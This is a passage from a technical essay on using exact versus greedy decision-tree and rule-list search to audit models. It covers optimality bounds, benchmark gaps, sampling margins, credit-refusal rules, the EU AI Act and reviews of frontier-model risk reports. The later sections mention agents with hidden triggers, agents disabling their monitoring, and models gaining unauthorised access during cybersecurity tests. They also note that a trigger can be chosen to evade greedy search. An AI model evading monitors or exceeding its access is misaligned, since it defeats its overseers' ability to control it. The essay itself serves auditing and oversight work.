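These limits suit an auditor who can query a model and collect many labels, because extra cases add little computation. Extra features add much more, and numerical columns produce many of them. If a learner accepts only yes-or-no features, keeping every possible threshold requires one feature for each gap between neighbouring values. A column with 1,000 different incomes becomes 999 features, far more than the feature counts in the table. Grouping incomes into a few ranges avoids this but, as the Occupancy data showed, can make the certified tree perform worse than a greedy one.

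Some recent programs search the thresholds directly. Quant-BnB (2022) splits at quantiles, such as the median, and uses the results to bound the errors for thresholds between them, but it only works up to depth three. ConTree (Brita and colleagues, 2025) uses the similarity between neighbouring thresholds. Suppose the best tree that first splits on whether income exceeds 20,000 makes 50 errors, and the program has already found a tree with 30. Moving the threshold past 20 people can remove at most 20 errors, so no threshold in that range can give fewer than 30, and ConTree can skip them all. It can therefore prove that a tree is optimal on the original numbers, though each additional distinct value adds computation.

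### What a stopped run still proves

An auditor who runs out of time can still use the results of an unfinished search. At any moment, the program has a best score so far and a set of groups it has not ruled out, each with a lower bound. No candidate can score below the lowest of these bounds, so the optimality gap is at most the difference between that bound and the best score found.

Suppose CORELS stops with a best score of 0.16 and the lowest remaining bound is 0.13. The best score is then at most 0.03 above the optimum. If λ is 0.01 and the best list has three rules, that list disagrees with the model on 13% of cases, so its fidelity is 0.87. Any other three-rule list must disagree on at least 10%, so none can have a fidelity above 0.90. An auditor who requires a three-rule surrogate with fidelity 0.95 already knows that none exists, but one who requires 0.89 has to let the run continue.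 Because the bound applies to the score, which includes the penalty for each rule, a ten-rule list could still reach a fidelity of 0.97.

The proof usually takes much longer than finding the list. Angelino and colleagues measured both on the New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon, using 46 candidate rules:

| Penalty λ | Rules in the optimal list | Time to find it | Total time with proof |
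|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

A list can therefore be good even when a large gap remains. Without the bound for identical-looking cases, CORELS had found the optimal list for the reoffending data in seven of ten runs by the time the researchers stopped it. In a run that they tracked in detail, the proven bound was still far below the best score after more than two hours. An auditor in that position has the optimal list but cannot prove that it is optimal.

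Exact tree programs that use dynamic programming often complete one part of the tree before starting another, so a run that is stopped early may return a lopsided or unfinished tree that is less accurate than a greedy one. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) addresses this problem for numerical features. An "anytime" algorithm finds a usable tree early and keeps improving it. An auditor can also run a greedy learner and keep whichever tree scores better. Any lower bound the exact program reports applies to the greedy tree too, provided that both programs use the same class of trees, data and objective.

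### Nearly optimal, with a weaker proof

When a full proof would take too much computation, an auditor can use SPLIT, which searches exactly near the root and greedily below. When GOSDT's search reaches a chosen depth, SPLIT grows a greedy subtree and uses its score as both the lower and the upper bound, so GOSDT treats that part as solved. After the search, SPLIT can replace each greedy subtree with an optimal one for the same cases.

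For a tree of depth *d*, switching to greedy splits at about half the depth is fastest. With *k* features, this reduces the running time by a factor that grows with *k* to the power (*d* − 1)/2, or *k*² at depth five. On data on Washington bicycle rentals, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about ten and the simpler variant LicketySPLIT about one. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* reports that the trees from both faster methods were about as accurate and small as the optimal ones.

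SPLIT guarantees that its tree does no worse than a greedy tree. This is much weaker than GOSDT's guarantee, because it gives no lower bound on what other trees could achieve. An auditor could use SPLIT to find a good surrogate quickly, but not to show that a poor surrogate is the best available. The same is true of a 2024 method by Schidler and Szeider, which trains a greedy tree and then uses a satisfiability solver to improve small parts of it.

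Other work tries to make larger problems manageable. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) reduces the number of features and cases, and *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives up exactness to build deeper trees. *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) keeps exactness but puts a small statistical model in each leaf instead of a single output. Fitting these models is slow, so the program calculates a lower bound partway through and abandons the leaf if the bound shows it cannot be part of the best tree. Similar methods might eventually certify surrogates for systems that output probabilities.

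For rule lists, random sampling can replace part of the proof. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, introduce SamRuLe, which draws a random sample of the data and runs an exact learner such as CORELS on it. Let *L* be the score of the list it returns and *L*\* the best possible score, both measured on the full data. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, SamRuLe guarantees that

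$$L \le L^* + \varepsilon \cdot \max\{L^*, \theta\}$$

The user chooses ε and θ. With ε at 0.5 and θ at 0.02, the returned list's score is within 0.01 of the best score if the best score is 0.02 or lower, and at most 1.5 times the best score otherwise.

The required sample size grows with the number of rules allowed and the number of conditions in each, but only with the logarithm of the number of features. It does not depend on the size of the full dataset. For lists of up to three single-condition rules on 100 features, the settings above require about 32,000 cases. In tests on eight datasets of roughly a million cases or more, some enlarged by copying, SamRuLe was up to 100 times faster than CORELS run on the full data. Its lists were also much closer to the optimum than the guarantee required.

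For audits, this kind of guarantee has an advantage over a certificate from CORELS, which covers only the cases in the dataset. The "full data" in SamRuLe's guarantee could be every input that a system is likely to receive, as long as the auditor can draw from them at random. The guarantee can also support a negative finding. If the returned list scores 0.15 on the full data and ε is 0.5, the best list in the class must score at least 0.10, with 95% confidence. That would be enough to reject a claim that three simple rules reproduce 95% of the system's decisions, provided the penalty on three rules adds less than 0.05 to the score. Telling a fidelity of 0.88 from one of 0.85 would require a smaller ε, and halving ε roughly quadruples the sample size needed.

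## How far greedy models fall short in practice

An exact tree never scores worse than a greedy tree from the same class on the data used to build both. Benchmarks measure how large the difference usually is and whether it holds on new data. Leo Breiman, a co-inventor of CART, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that the B applies to CART rather than to trees in general, because a good tree may exist that CART cannot find.

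### The largest comparison

Van der Linden and colleagues compared exact and greedy trees on 180 datasets from OpenML, a public repository. Each dataset had two possible outcomes, 40 to 100,000 cases and at most 50 features. They cut numerical features at ten points, trained on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the rest, and repeated this for five different splits. They built the exact trees with STreeD and the greedy ones with a version of CART. For both, they set the size of the trees by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and keeps the setting that predicts it best. They also generated artificial data from random trees, so that they knew the right answer.

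They used these experiments to check six claims from earlier papers:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact trees are 1–2 percentage points more accurate than greedy trees, up to depth four | Supported |
| Exact trees offer a better trade-off between accuracy and size | Supported |
| The gap closes with more data | Refuted |
| Greedy trees stay accurate if the data grow in proportion to the size of the true tree | Refuted |
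| Exact trees are more likely to overfit | Refuted for tuned trees |
| Cases pass through about as many questions in a greedy tree as in an exact one | Supported, except in very noisy data |

On unseen data, the exact trees were more accurate by an average of 1.3 points at depth three and 1.0 point at depth four. At depth four, the advantage was 1.6 points (standard error 0.2) on datasets with more than 250 cases. On those with 250 or fewer, it was 0.2 points (standard error 0.4), which is indistinguishable from zero. Very small datasets are a poor test because a dataset of 40 cases leaves eight for testing, so one error changes the accuracy by 12.5 points.

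To measure the trade-off between accuracy and size, the researchers combined the accuracies of trees of different sizes into one figure:

$$\mathrm{SWA}_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{acc}_i / i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i}$$

Here acc*ᵢ* is the accuracy on unseen data of a tree with *i* leaves, so a tree with two leaves counts ten times as much as one with 20. The exact trees had a significantly higher average on the real datasets. On one illustrative artificial dataset, the figures were 84.7% for exact trees and 84.0% for greedy ones. The exact trees were more accurate at small sizes, and the greedy trees caught up as they grew.

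The average gap may be small partly because good trees contain many greedy choices. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* collected all the trees that scored close to the optimum on six datasets and measured the share of their splits that a greedy program would also have made. This share generally rose with distance from the root.

### Why earlier reports differ

Reports of a one- to two-point advantage for optimal trees go back to Bertsimas and Dunn (2017), who compared CART with trees from an integer-programming solver. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the solver was so slow that most of the analysis was limited to datasets of 100 cases or trees of depth two. On larger problems the solver did not reach a proven optimum, so those results are weak evidence about what optimal trees can do.

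*MurTree* (2020), which introduced the exact program of the same name, reports experiments on 84 datasets. When MurTree's trees had the same depth and number of questions as CART's, they fitted the training data better but were about equally accurate on unseen data. When they could be any size up to that of CART's trees, they did better on most datasets, and when they could be any size up to depth four, they did better consistently.

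However, the researchers chose each program's settings by its accuracy on the test cases. This inflates the measured accuracy of every method, especially those with more settings to try. When the settings could be chosen freely, MurTree had 20 combinations of depth and size, while CART had four depths. The later study by van der Linden and colleagues tuned only on training data and still found an advantage of about one point for optimal trees.

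Some gaps are much larger than the average. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* cites the MurTree researchers' finding of gaps of up to ten points on some datasets. Brita and colleagues report that their exact trees of depth three were 5% more accurate than CART's on average, and 0.7% more accurate than exact trees limited to coarser thresholds. Most of the advantage over CART therefore came from exact search rather than finer thresholds. But the 5% average covers only 16 datasets, so a few large gaps could account for much of it.

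Hu and colleagues measured accuracy on the training data, which is closer to what a certificate covers. On seven datasets, they found that trees from other methods were often, but not always, optimal or close to it. The two largest gaps they illustrate are with BinOCT, which is an optimising program rather than a greedy one. On Monk1, a small artificial benchmark, their tree was 100% accurate and BinOCT's was 91.1% accurate. On tic-tac-toe boards, the figures were 82.9% and 76.7%. BinOCT considers only trees in which every path has the same length, so it used unnecessary splits to make the paths equal. On these two datasets, that restriction reduced accuracy more than greedy search does on average.

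Studies that reach opposite conclusions have often made different comparisons. Papers that propose exact programs nearly always hold the exact and greedy trees to the same size limit, and they report that the exact tree performs better. Other papers compare a small exact tree with a greedy tree of any size and sometimes report that the exact tree performs worse. Both results can be correct, but an auditor who needs a surrogate that people can read should look at the comparisons that use the same size limit.

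Pellegrina and Vandin compared near-optimal rule lists with lists from two other methods on eight datasets, using the same score as CORELS, measured on the full data. RIPPER, the greedy learner, had the worst score on all six datasets where it finished within 12 hours. Some of its shortfall may come from longer lists, since the score penalises length. SBRL, which searches by random sampling, matched the near-optimal lists on four datasets and did worse on the others. On Adult, a dataset for predicting high income from census records, SBRL scored 0.238 in all ten runs, while the optimal list of up to four rules scored 0.176.

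### More data and the true splits

Van der Linden and colleagues tested whether a larger sample would remove the gap, using artificial data from random trees of depth three. With fewer than 1,000 cases, exact trees were more accurate than greedy ones. With more cases, CART matched the exact trees' 100% accuracy on unseen data only when it had no depth limit, and it then used 11 leaves where eight would do. With a depth limit, CART stopped improving at about 98%. Even a limit of four, one level more than the true tree needed, was not enough for CART to recover the true tree.

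More cases help only if they change which questions the greedy program chooses. If a misleading question has the highest gain at the root, it will usually still have the highest gain in a larger sample.

A result for trees that predict numbers points the same way. *Efficient Subgroup Analysis via Optimal Trees with Global Parameter Fusion* (2026) derives an upper limit on CART's expected squared error at depth *K* with *N* cases. In simplified form, it is

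$$\frac{a}{K+b} + \frac{2^K\, c(N)}{N}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants and *c*(*N*) grows much more slowly than *N*. At a fixed depth, the second term disappears as the data grow, but the first does not. The corresponding limit for the optimal tree has no such first term. Since these are upper limits, they do not prove that a gap must remain. The artificial data in *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) do show one growing: with larger training sets, accuracy rose by 10.8% for exact trees and by 9.5% for depth-limited greedy trees.

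When van der Linden and colleagues made the true tree deeper and supplied 50 cases for each of its leaves, exact trees stayed close to 100% accurate while greedy trees became much less accurate. A deeper tree requires more correct choices, so a greedy program has more chances to make a mistake.

The researchers also checked how many of the true tree's splits each program recovered, and how many of the splits it reported were false. As the sample grew, both programs recovered about the same share of true splits, but the exact trees contained fewer false ones. With more features, CART's false splits increased and its accuracy fell, while the exact trees stayed perfectly accurate.

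A false split can do an auditor more harm than losing a point of accuracy, because it suggests that the model depends on a condition it does not use, like the time of day in the confirmation log. Two trees can therefore agree with the model equally often and still lead the auditor to different conclusions about which conditions the model uses.

### What large greedy trees can do

Without a size limit, greedy trees can match or beat small exact ones. Across the 180 datasets, CART with no depth limit was slightly more accurate than exact trees of depth four, though the difference was not statistically significant. On three large datasets, CART kept improving as the researchers added data, and its trees grew to up to tens of thousands of nodes.

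On the Electricity dataset, the exact and greedy trees were about equally accurate with 10,000 training cases, but the exact tree had eight leaves and the greedy tree had more than 100. A reader can check eight leaves one by one and see every condition that leads to a given output. Checking more than 100 is slow and error-prone, and checking thousands is impractical.

A large greedy tree may be larger than the task needs. In *Talking Trees* (2025), tuned CART trees averaged about 80 leaves, while trees built by an AI agent averaged 21. The agent's trees also did better than a strengthened version of CART on 16 of 17 main measures. The agent could use the meaning of the features, so its advantage did not come from search alone. Its trees also did better than DPDT on 19 of 24 classification measures and better than SAT on 13 of 24. Neither of these learners builds trees in the usual greedy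 way.

Following a single decision through a large tree can still be easy. Greedy and exact trees asked nearly the same average number of questions per case in almost all of the artificial tests, and differed clearly only when the data were very noisy. The larger tree may therefore be acceptable to an auditor who wants to know why the model refused one applicant, but an auditor checking whether it ever refuses people for a prohibited reason has to read the whole tree.

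### The overfitting dispute

A tree overfits when it matches chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in new cases. Thomas Dietterich argued in 1995 that exact trees are more prone to this than greedy ones. The objection is reasonable, since wider searches for rules can also overfit, and a certificate of optimality applies only to the training data.

Van der Linden and colleagues found that the objection holds for untuned trees. On small samples from the three large datasets, exact trees of depth three were less accurate on unseen cases than greedy trees with the same limit. When cross-validation chose the tree size, the exact trees were consistently better. When the researchers added errors to the features or labels of artificial data, tuned exact trees remained more accurate than greedy ones and showed no sign of being more sensitive to noise.

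Their explanation is that the same size limit constrains the two programs differently. A greedy tree wastes some of its splits, so with eight leaves it can fit less noise than an exact tree can. The exact program reaches the same accuracy with fewer leaves, and tuning can select that smaller size. This may also be why MurTree lost its advantage on unseen data when it had to use the size that suited CART. An auditor who sets a limit of eight leaves for readability should therefore allow the exact program to return a smaller tree if tuning selects one.

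### When the labels come from a model

The labels in most of these benchmarks are facts about the world, such as whether a borrower repaid. Researchers cannot produce more of them at will, and they can be noisy because two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. But an auditor can generate many labels by querying a model, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. These labels can still be noisy if the model chooses its outputs partly at random, or if the surrogate cannot use some of the information the model receives.

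A standard calculation shows how far a large sample reduces the risk of overfitting. Suppose a surrogate may be any tree of depth three on 100 yes-or-no features. Such a tree has seven questions and eight leaves, so there are at most 100⁷ × 2⁸ trees, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁶. If the auditor draws *N* inputs at random from the distribution of interest, then with 95% probability the measured fidelity of every one of these trees is within ε of its true fidelity, where

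$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2 \times 2.6 \times 10^{16} / 0.05\big)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 inputs, ε is 14 points, which guarantees almost nothing. It falls to 1.4 points with 100,000 inputs and to less than half a point with a million. With a million inputs, the tree with the highest measured fidelity has a true fidelity within one point of the best possible for a tree of that size. STreeD can search a sample that large in minutes at most. These values of ε are worst-case figures, and the actual error is usually smaller.

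Plentiful, noise-free labels therefore weaken the overfitting objection considerably, but they do not ensure that a small tree can reproduce the model. In the study by van der Linden and colleagues, the closest test to this situation used artificial data labelled according to a weighted sum of the features, a rule that no small tree can copy exactly. Exact trees were more accurate than greedy trees with the same depth limit at every sample size and number of features tested. When the data had little or no noise, greedy trees without a depth limit were more accurate still, but much larger.

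An auditor's situation is thus more like the larger datasets than the small ones. Exact trees had an average advantage of 1.6 points on the larger datasets, but that is only a rough guide, because it measures how well trees predict real outcomes rather than how well they agree with a model.

### Whether an auditor could see the gap

A gap of one or two points may be too small to detect in a modest test. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the model on a share *p* of *n* fresh inputs, meaning inputs that played no part in fitting it. The usual 95% margin of error is

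$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a fidelity of 0.95 on 1,000 inputs, this is ±1.35 points. The true fidelity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.936 to 0.964.

Now suppose an exact surrogate scores 0.965, which is 1.5 points better. If the auditor tested the two surrogates on separate samples of 1,000 inputs, the margin on the difference would be ±1.8 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Testing both on the same inputs is more precise, because the inputs on which they agree cannot affect the difference. If the model has two possible outputs, exactly one surrogate is right whenever they disagree. Let *d* be the share of inputs on which they disagree and δ the difference in fidelity. The margin is then

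$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

When *d* is 3% and δ is 1.5 points, only the exact surrogate is right on 2.25% of inputs, and only the greedy one is right on 0.75%. The margin of error on δ is about ±1.1 points, so the auditor can conclude that the exact surrogate is better.

| Fresh inputs | Margin on one fidelity of 0.95 | Margin on the gap, separate inputs | Margin on the gap, same inputs |
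|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.35 points | ±1.77 points | ±1.07 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.43 points | ±0.56 points | ±0.34 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.14 points | ±0.18 points | ±0.11 points |

Even when both surrogates are tested on the same inputs, 1,000 cases are only just enough to detect a 1.5-point gap. If the surrogates disagree on 3% of inputs, the test would detect a true gap of that size about 78% of the time, compared with 38% for separate samples. Using the same inputs helps less as the surrogates disagree more. Surrogates with fidelities of 0.95 and 0.965 may disagree on anywhere from 1.5% to 8.5% of inputs, which gives margins from ±0.75 to ±1.8 points. At 8.5%, the two never make the same mistake, and sharing inputs brings no gain.

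An auditor who can query the model freely can easily shrink these margins of error. At a disagreement rate of 3%, about 1,150 inputs reduce the margin to one percentage point, and about 29,000 reduce it to 0.2 points. But measuring how far the greedy surrogate falls short also requires the optimal one, however many inputs the auditor tests.

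## Which audit verdicts can turn on the gap

Knowing how far a greedy surrogate falls short of the best one matters to an auditor only if it could change the verdict. Many verdicts depend on whether a score reaches a threshold. Suppose a bank will buy a lending model only if some three-rule list agrees with it on at least 90% of applications. Greedy and exact search give different answers only when

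$$s_{\text{greedy}} < \tau \le s_{\text{best}}$$

where τ is the threshold, *s*(greedy) is the score of the greedy list and *s*(best) is the best score in the class. With a threshold of 0.90, four cases show how this works:

| Greedy score | Best score | Does greedy search reach 0.90? | Does exact search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| 0.885 | 0.905 | no | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | no | no |
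| 0.60 (the confirmation log) | 1.00 | no | yes |

A gap of two points changes the verdict when the greedy score is 0.885, but not when it is 0.93 or 0.80. Since benchmark gaps average only one or two points, the greedy score usually has to be just below the threshold for the verdict to change. If greedy scores were spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.00 and every gap were 1.5 points, the two searches would disagree in 7.5% of audits. Hidden triggers like the one in the confirmation log are an exception, because their gap can be large enough to cross almost any threshold.

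On the same data, greedy search can produce a wrong "no" but never a wrong "yes". If the greedy list reaches 0.90, a list that good exists, and the auditor can stop searching. The harm from a wrong "no" depends on what the auditor was looking for. The bank would reject a lending model that meets its requirement. An auditor looking for a short rule that predicts an agent's misbehaviour would miss the rule and might pass the agent.

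### Settling the verdict before the search ends

The auditor often doesn't need to know the best score, only which side of the threshold it is on. Suppose the question is whether any tree of depth three reaches a fidelity of 0.90, and a greedy tree has reached 0.885. An exact program keeps lowering its upper bound, the highest fidelity that any tree it has not yet ruled out could have:

| Stage | Best tree found | Upper bound | Verdict |
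|---|---|---|---|
| After greedy search | 0.885 | none | undecided |
| Early in the exact search | 0.885 | 0.93 | undecided |
| Later in the exact search | 0.885 | 0.89 | no tree reaches 0.90 |

The auditor can stop at a bound of 0.89, even though the best tree's fidelity could be anywhere from 0.885 to 0.89. The auditor could also have stopped early if the program had found a tree with a fidelity of 0.902, whatever the bound was.

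The auditor can save more time by giving the program the threshold at the start. A search for the best tree has to examine a group of trees that can score at most 0.895, because one of them might beat 0.885. A search for a tree that reaches 0.90 can discard the whole group. If the program runs out of groups without finding such a tree, none exists. This kind of search is usually fastest when the threshold is far above the best score and slowest when the two are close.

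The bound applies only to the inputs in the dataset, so a verdict about all the inputs the system will receive needs a margin for sampling error. For trees of depth three on 100 yes-or-no features, the worst-case margin from the previous section is about 0.5 points with a million random inputs and 1.4 points with 100,000. A bound of 0.89 therefore rules out a true fidelity of 0.90 with 95% confidence if the dataset has a million inputs, but not if it has 100,000, because the true fidelity could then be as high as 0.904.

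### What each form of claim needs

Whether an auditor needs a bound at all depends on the logical form of the claim:

| Claim | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Some three-rule list predicts the misbehaviour with a fidelity of at least 0.90 | One such list | A bound below 0.90 on every three-rule list |
| No three-rule list does so | A bound below 0.90 on every three-rule list | One such list |
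| No simpler model is as accurate as this one | A bound on the accuracy of every simpler model | One simpler model that is as accurate |
| No equally accurate model is fairer than this one | A bound on how fair any equally accurate model can be | One fairer model that is as accurate |
| This rule holds for every possible applicant | A validity proof | One applicant for whom it fails |

An auditor can prove that a short rule exists by producing one and checking it on fresh inputs, whether the rule came from an exact search, a greedy search or a guess. But to prove that no such rule exists, the auditor has to account for every rule in the class, including those the search never evaluated.

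A greedy search that finds no trigger is still some evidence that none exists. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the search would find a trigger if there were one. Suppose one system in ten has a short trigger, and greedy search finds 80% of such triggers. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that this system has one falls from 10% to about 2%. But if every trigger were of the kind in the confirmation log, which greedy search cannot find, the chance would stay at 10%.

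Searches through records have the same weakness. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other incident as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but it still relies on neither the filter nor Claude having missed such an incident.

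Another negative claim is that a system does not need one of its inputs. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives the example of a delivery form with an address and a box for requiring a signature. If the company removes the box, two orders to the same address look identical even though one requires a handover and the other allows the driver to leave the parcel. One such pair proves that the system needs the input. To prove that the input is unnecessary, an auditor has to show that no such pair exists among all the cases the system accepts. When the system is a compact logical circuit, this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. Simas's proposed audit can end with a certificate, a conflicting pair or no verdict.

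Simas also shows how much the answer can depend on which inputs count. A digit classifier read 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 images not used in training, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. To do so for all 4.3 billion possible inputs, the minimum was 15. The classifier was a decision tree, so Simas could establish this by comparing its leaves instead of trying every input.

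Proving that no smaller explanation exists is sometimes easy. If a system accepts every combination of input values, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs that determines its output. For each input in that set, two cases differ only in that input and produce different outputs, so fifteen such pairs, one for each block, prove that the digit classifier needs 15 blocks. This shortcut fails when some combinations are missing, as they often are in a log. If two settings were always on or off together in the recorded cases, either one might explain the behaviour alone, and no pair of cases in the log would show which one the system needs.

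### When a search pays for itself

After a greedy search has failed to reach the threshold, an exact search is worth its cost on average if

$$P_{\text{flip}} \times C_{\text{wrong}} > C_{\text{search}}$$

Here *P*(flip) is the chance that the best score reaches the threshold even though the greedy score did not, *C*(wrong) is the cost of a wrong verdict, and *C*(search) is the cost of the exact search. The following figures are illustrative, again with a threshold of 0.90:

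| Greedy score | Chance of a flip | Cost of a wrong verdict | Expected benefit | Cost of search | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.885 | 30% | €200,000 | €60,000 | €500 | yes |
| 0.80 | 1% | €200,000 | €2,000 | €500 | yes |
| 0.80 | 1% | €10,000 | €100 | €500 | no |
| 0.885 | 30% | €200,000 | €60,000 | €80,000 | no |

If a wrong verdict costs €200,000 and the search costs €500, the search pays for itself whenever the chance that it flips the verdict is above 0.25%. An auditor therefore needs a good reason to skip the search when the problem is small enough to solve in minutes.

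For larger problems, the program may run out of time. Suppose a €20,000 run has a one-in-four chance of finding a good enough tree if one exists. If there is a 30% chance that the verdict would flip, and a wrong verdict costs €200,000, the expected benefit is 0.30 × 0.25 × €200,000 = €15,000, which is less than the run costs.

The chance of a flip is the hardest figure to estimate. Benchmark gaps may be a reasonable guide for an ordinary lending model, but they are little help with an agent that might have a hidden trigger, because someone who planted a trigger could choose one that greedy search is known to miss. The auditor can also revise the estimate while the search is running. Once the upper bound has fallen to 0.93, a greedy tree that scores 0.885 can be at most 4.5 points below the best. Once the bound falls below 0.90, the verdict can no longer flip.

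### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

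Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

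The claim behind such a notice is that the system scored every factor listed and that the list omits no principal reason. The second part is a negative claim, but it is easy to check in an ordinary points system. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. The lender can calculate and sort all the shortfalls, so there is no optimality gap.

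But the choice of method may change the reasons. The CFPB also accepts a comparison with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for length of residence and 20 for existing debts. Applicants near the pass mark average 15 and 28, so residence has the larger shortfall, at 10 points against 8. All applicants average 12 and 32, which makes the shortfall larger for debts, at 12 points against 7. Because the lender may use either method, the rule does not define a single best explanation.

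Search matters when a complex model refuses applicants because of combinations of factors. If a lender uses a greedy program to find the reasons, it could miss a principal one, and the notice would break the rule. To prevent this, the lender would need proof about what the model itself uses. A certificate that a surrogate has the highest possible fidelity would not fix the problem, because even the best surrogate can mention a factor that the model never scored.

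### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The industry federation Leaseurope notes that systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk.

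Article 86 sets no minimum fidelity or limit on length, and it does not require an explanation to be better than the alternatives. A dispute would be about whether the explanation is clear and covers the main elements. As with credit refusals, an omitted element could make an explanation inadequate, but one that is longer or less elegant than necessary could still comply.

It is less clear when people can use this right. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The original proposal, as reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the final law kept that wording, the right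 to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But people may be unable to rely on Article 86 in practice before December 2027, because the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the duty to tell people that such a system was involved.

### Recidivism scores

In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, ProPublica claimed that the scores depended on race. Rudin's objection implies that even an optimal surrogate could not prove this from the scores alone.

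The other claim was implicit. Angelino and colleagues argue that people who used COMPAS assumed no transparent model would be accurate enough. A single transparent model of similar accuracy refutes this, and their three-rule list was one. A list from a greedy program, with no certificate, would have refuted it equally well. A greedy program may have been able to produce such a list, since the researchers found that CORELS was only sometimes more accurate than the greedy learners CART and C4.5 on unseen data.

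The certificate would have mattered if the best list found had been much less accurate than COMPAS, because it would have shown that the search had not missed a better list.

Rudin's proposed mandate, which would prohibit black boxes where an equally good interpretable model exists, comes closest to a rule that depends on exact search. The proof required would depend on who had the burden. A defendant who had to show that such a model existed would need only one example, but a vendor that had to show that none existed would need a bound on how well any interpretable model could perform. Exact programs can provide that bound only for limited classes, such as short rule lists or small trees.

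### Reviews of frontier models

Some developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, publish risk assessments, which outside organisations then review. One concern is misalignment, which means that a model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which is a negative claim expressed as a probability. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

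Exact search could not prove that an agent is free of misalignment, because nobody has a complete list of the forms misalignment could take. It could support narrower claims, for example that no short rule based on certain recorded features predicts when an agent disables its monitoring. A bound on such rules would exclude one kind of simple trigger, but not a trigger that depends on something the log doesn't record.

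*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the reviewers questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The reviewers assessed a written argument and did not fit a surrogate to the models, so no optimality gap could have changed their verdict.

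METR also judged the conclusion separately from the evidence for it in its reviews of a different risk, that AI might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's February report did not establish this. Among other flaws, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR based its own agreement partly on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

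In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, so a small error could mean the true figure is above two. Exact search would not help, because the uncertainty is in measuring the speed-up, and only more or better measurements can reduce it.

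None of these reviews required an optimal explanation. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it did not try to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic asks its evaluators to share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), which leaves the form of the argument open. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify.

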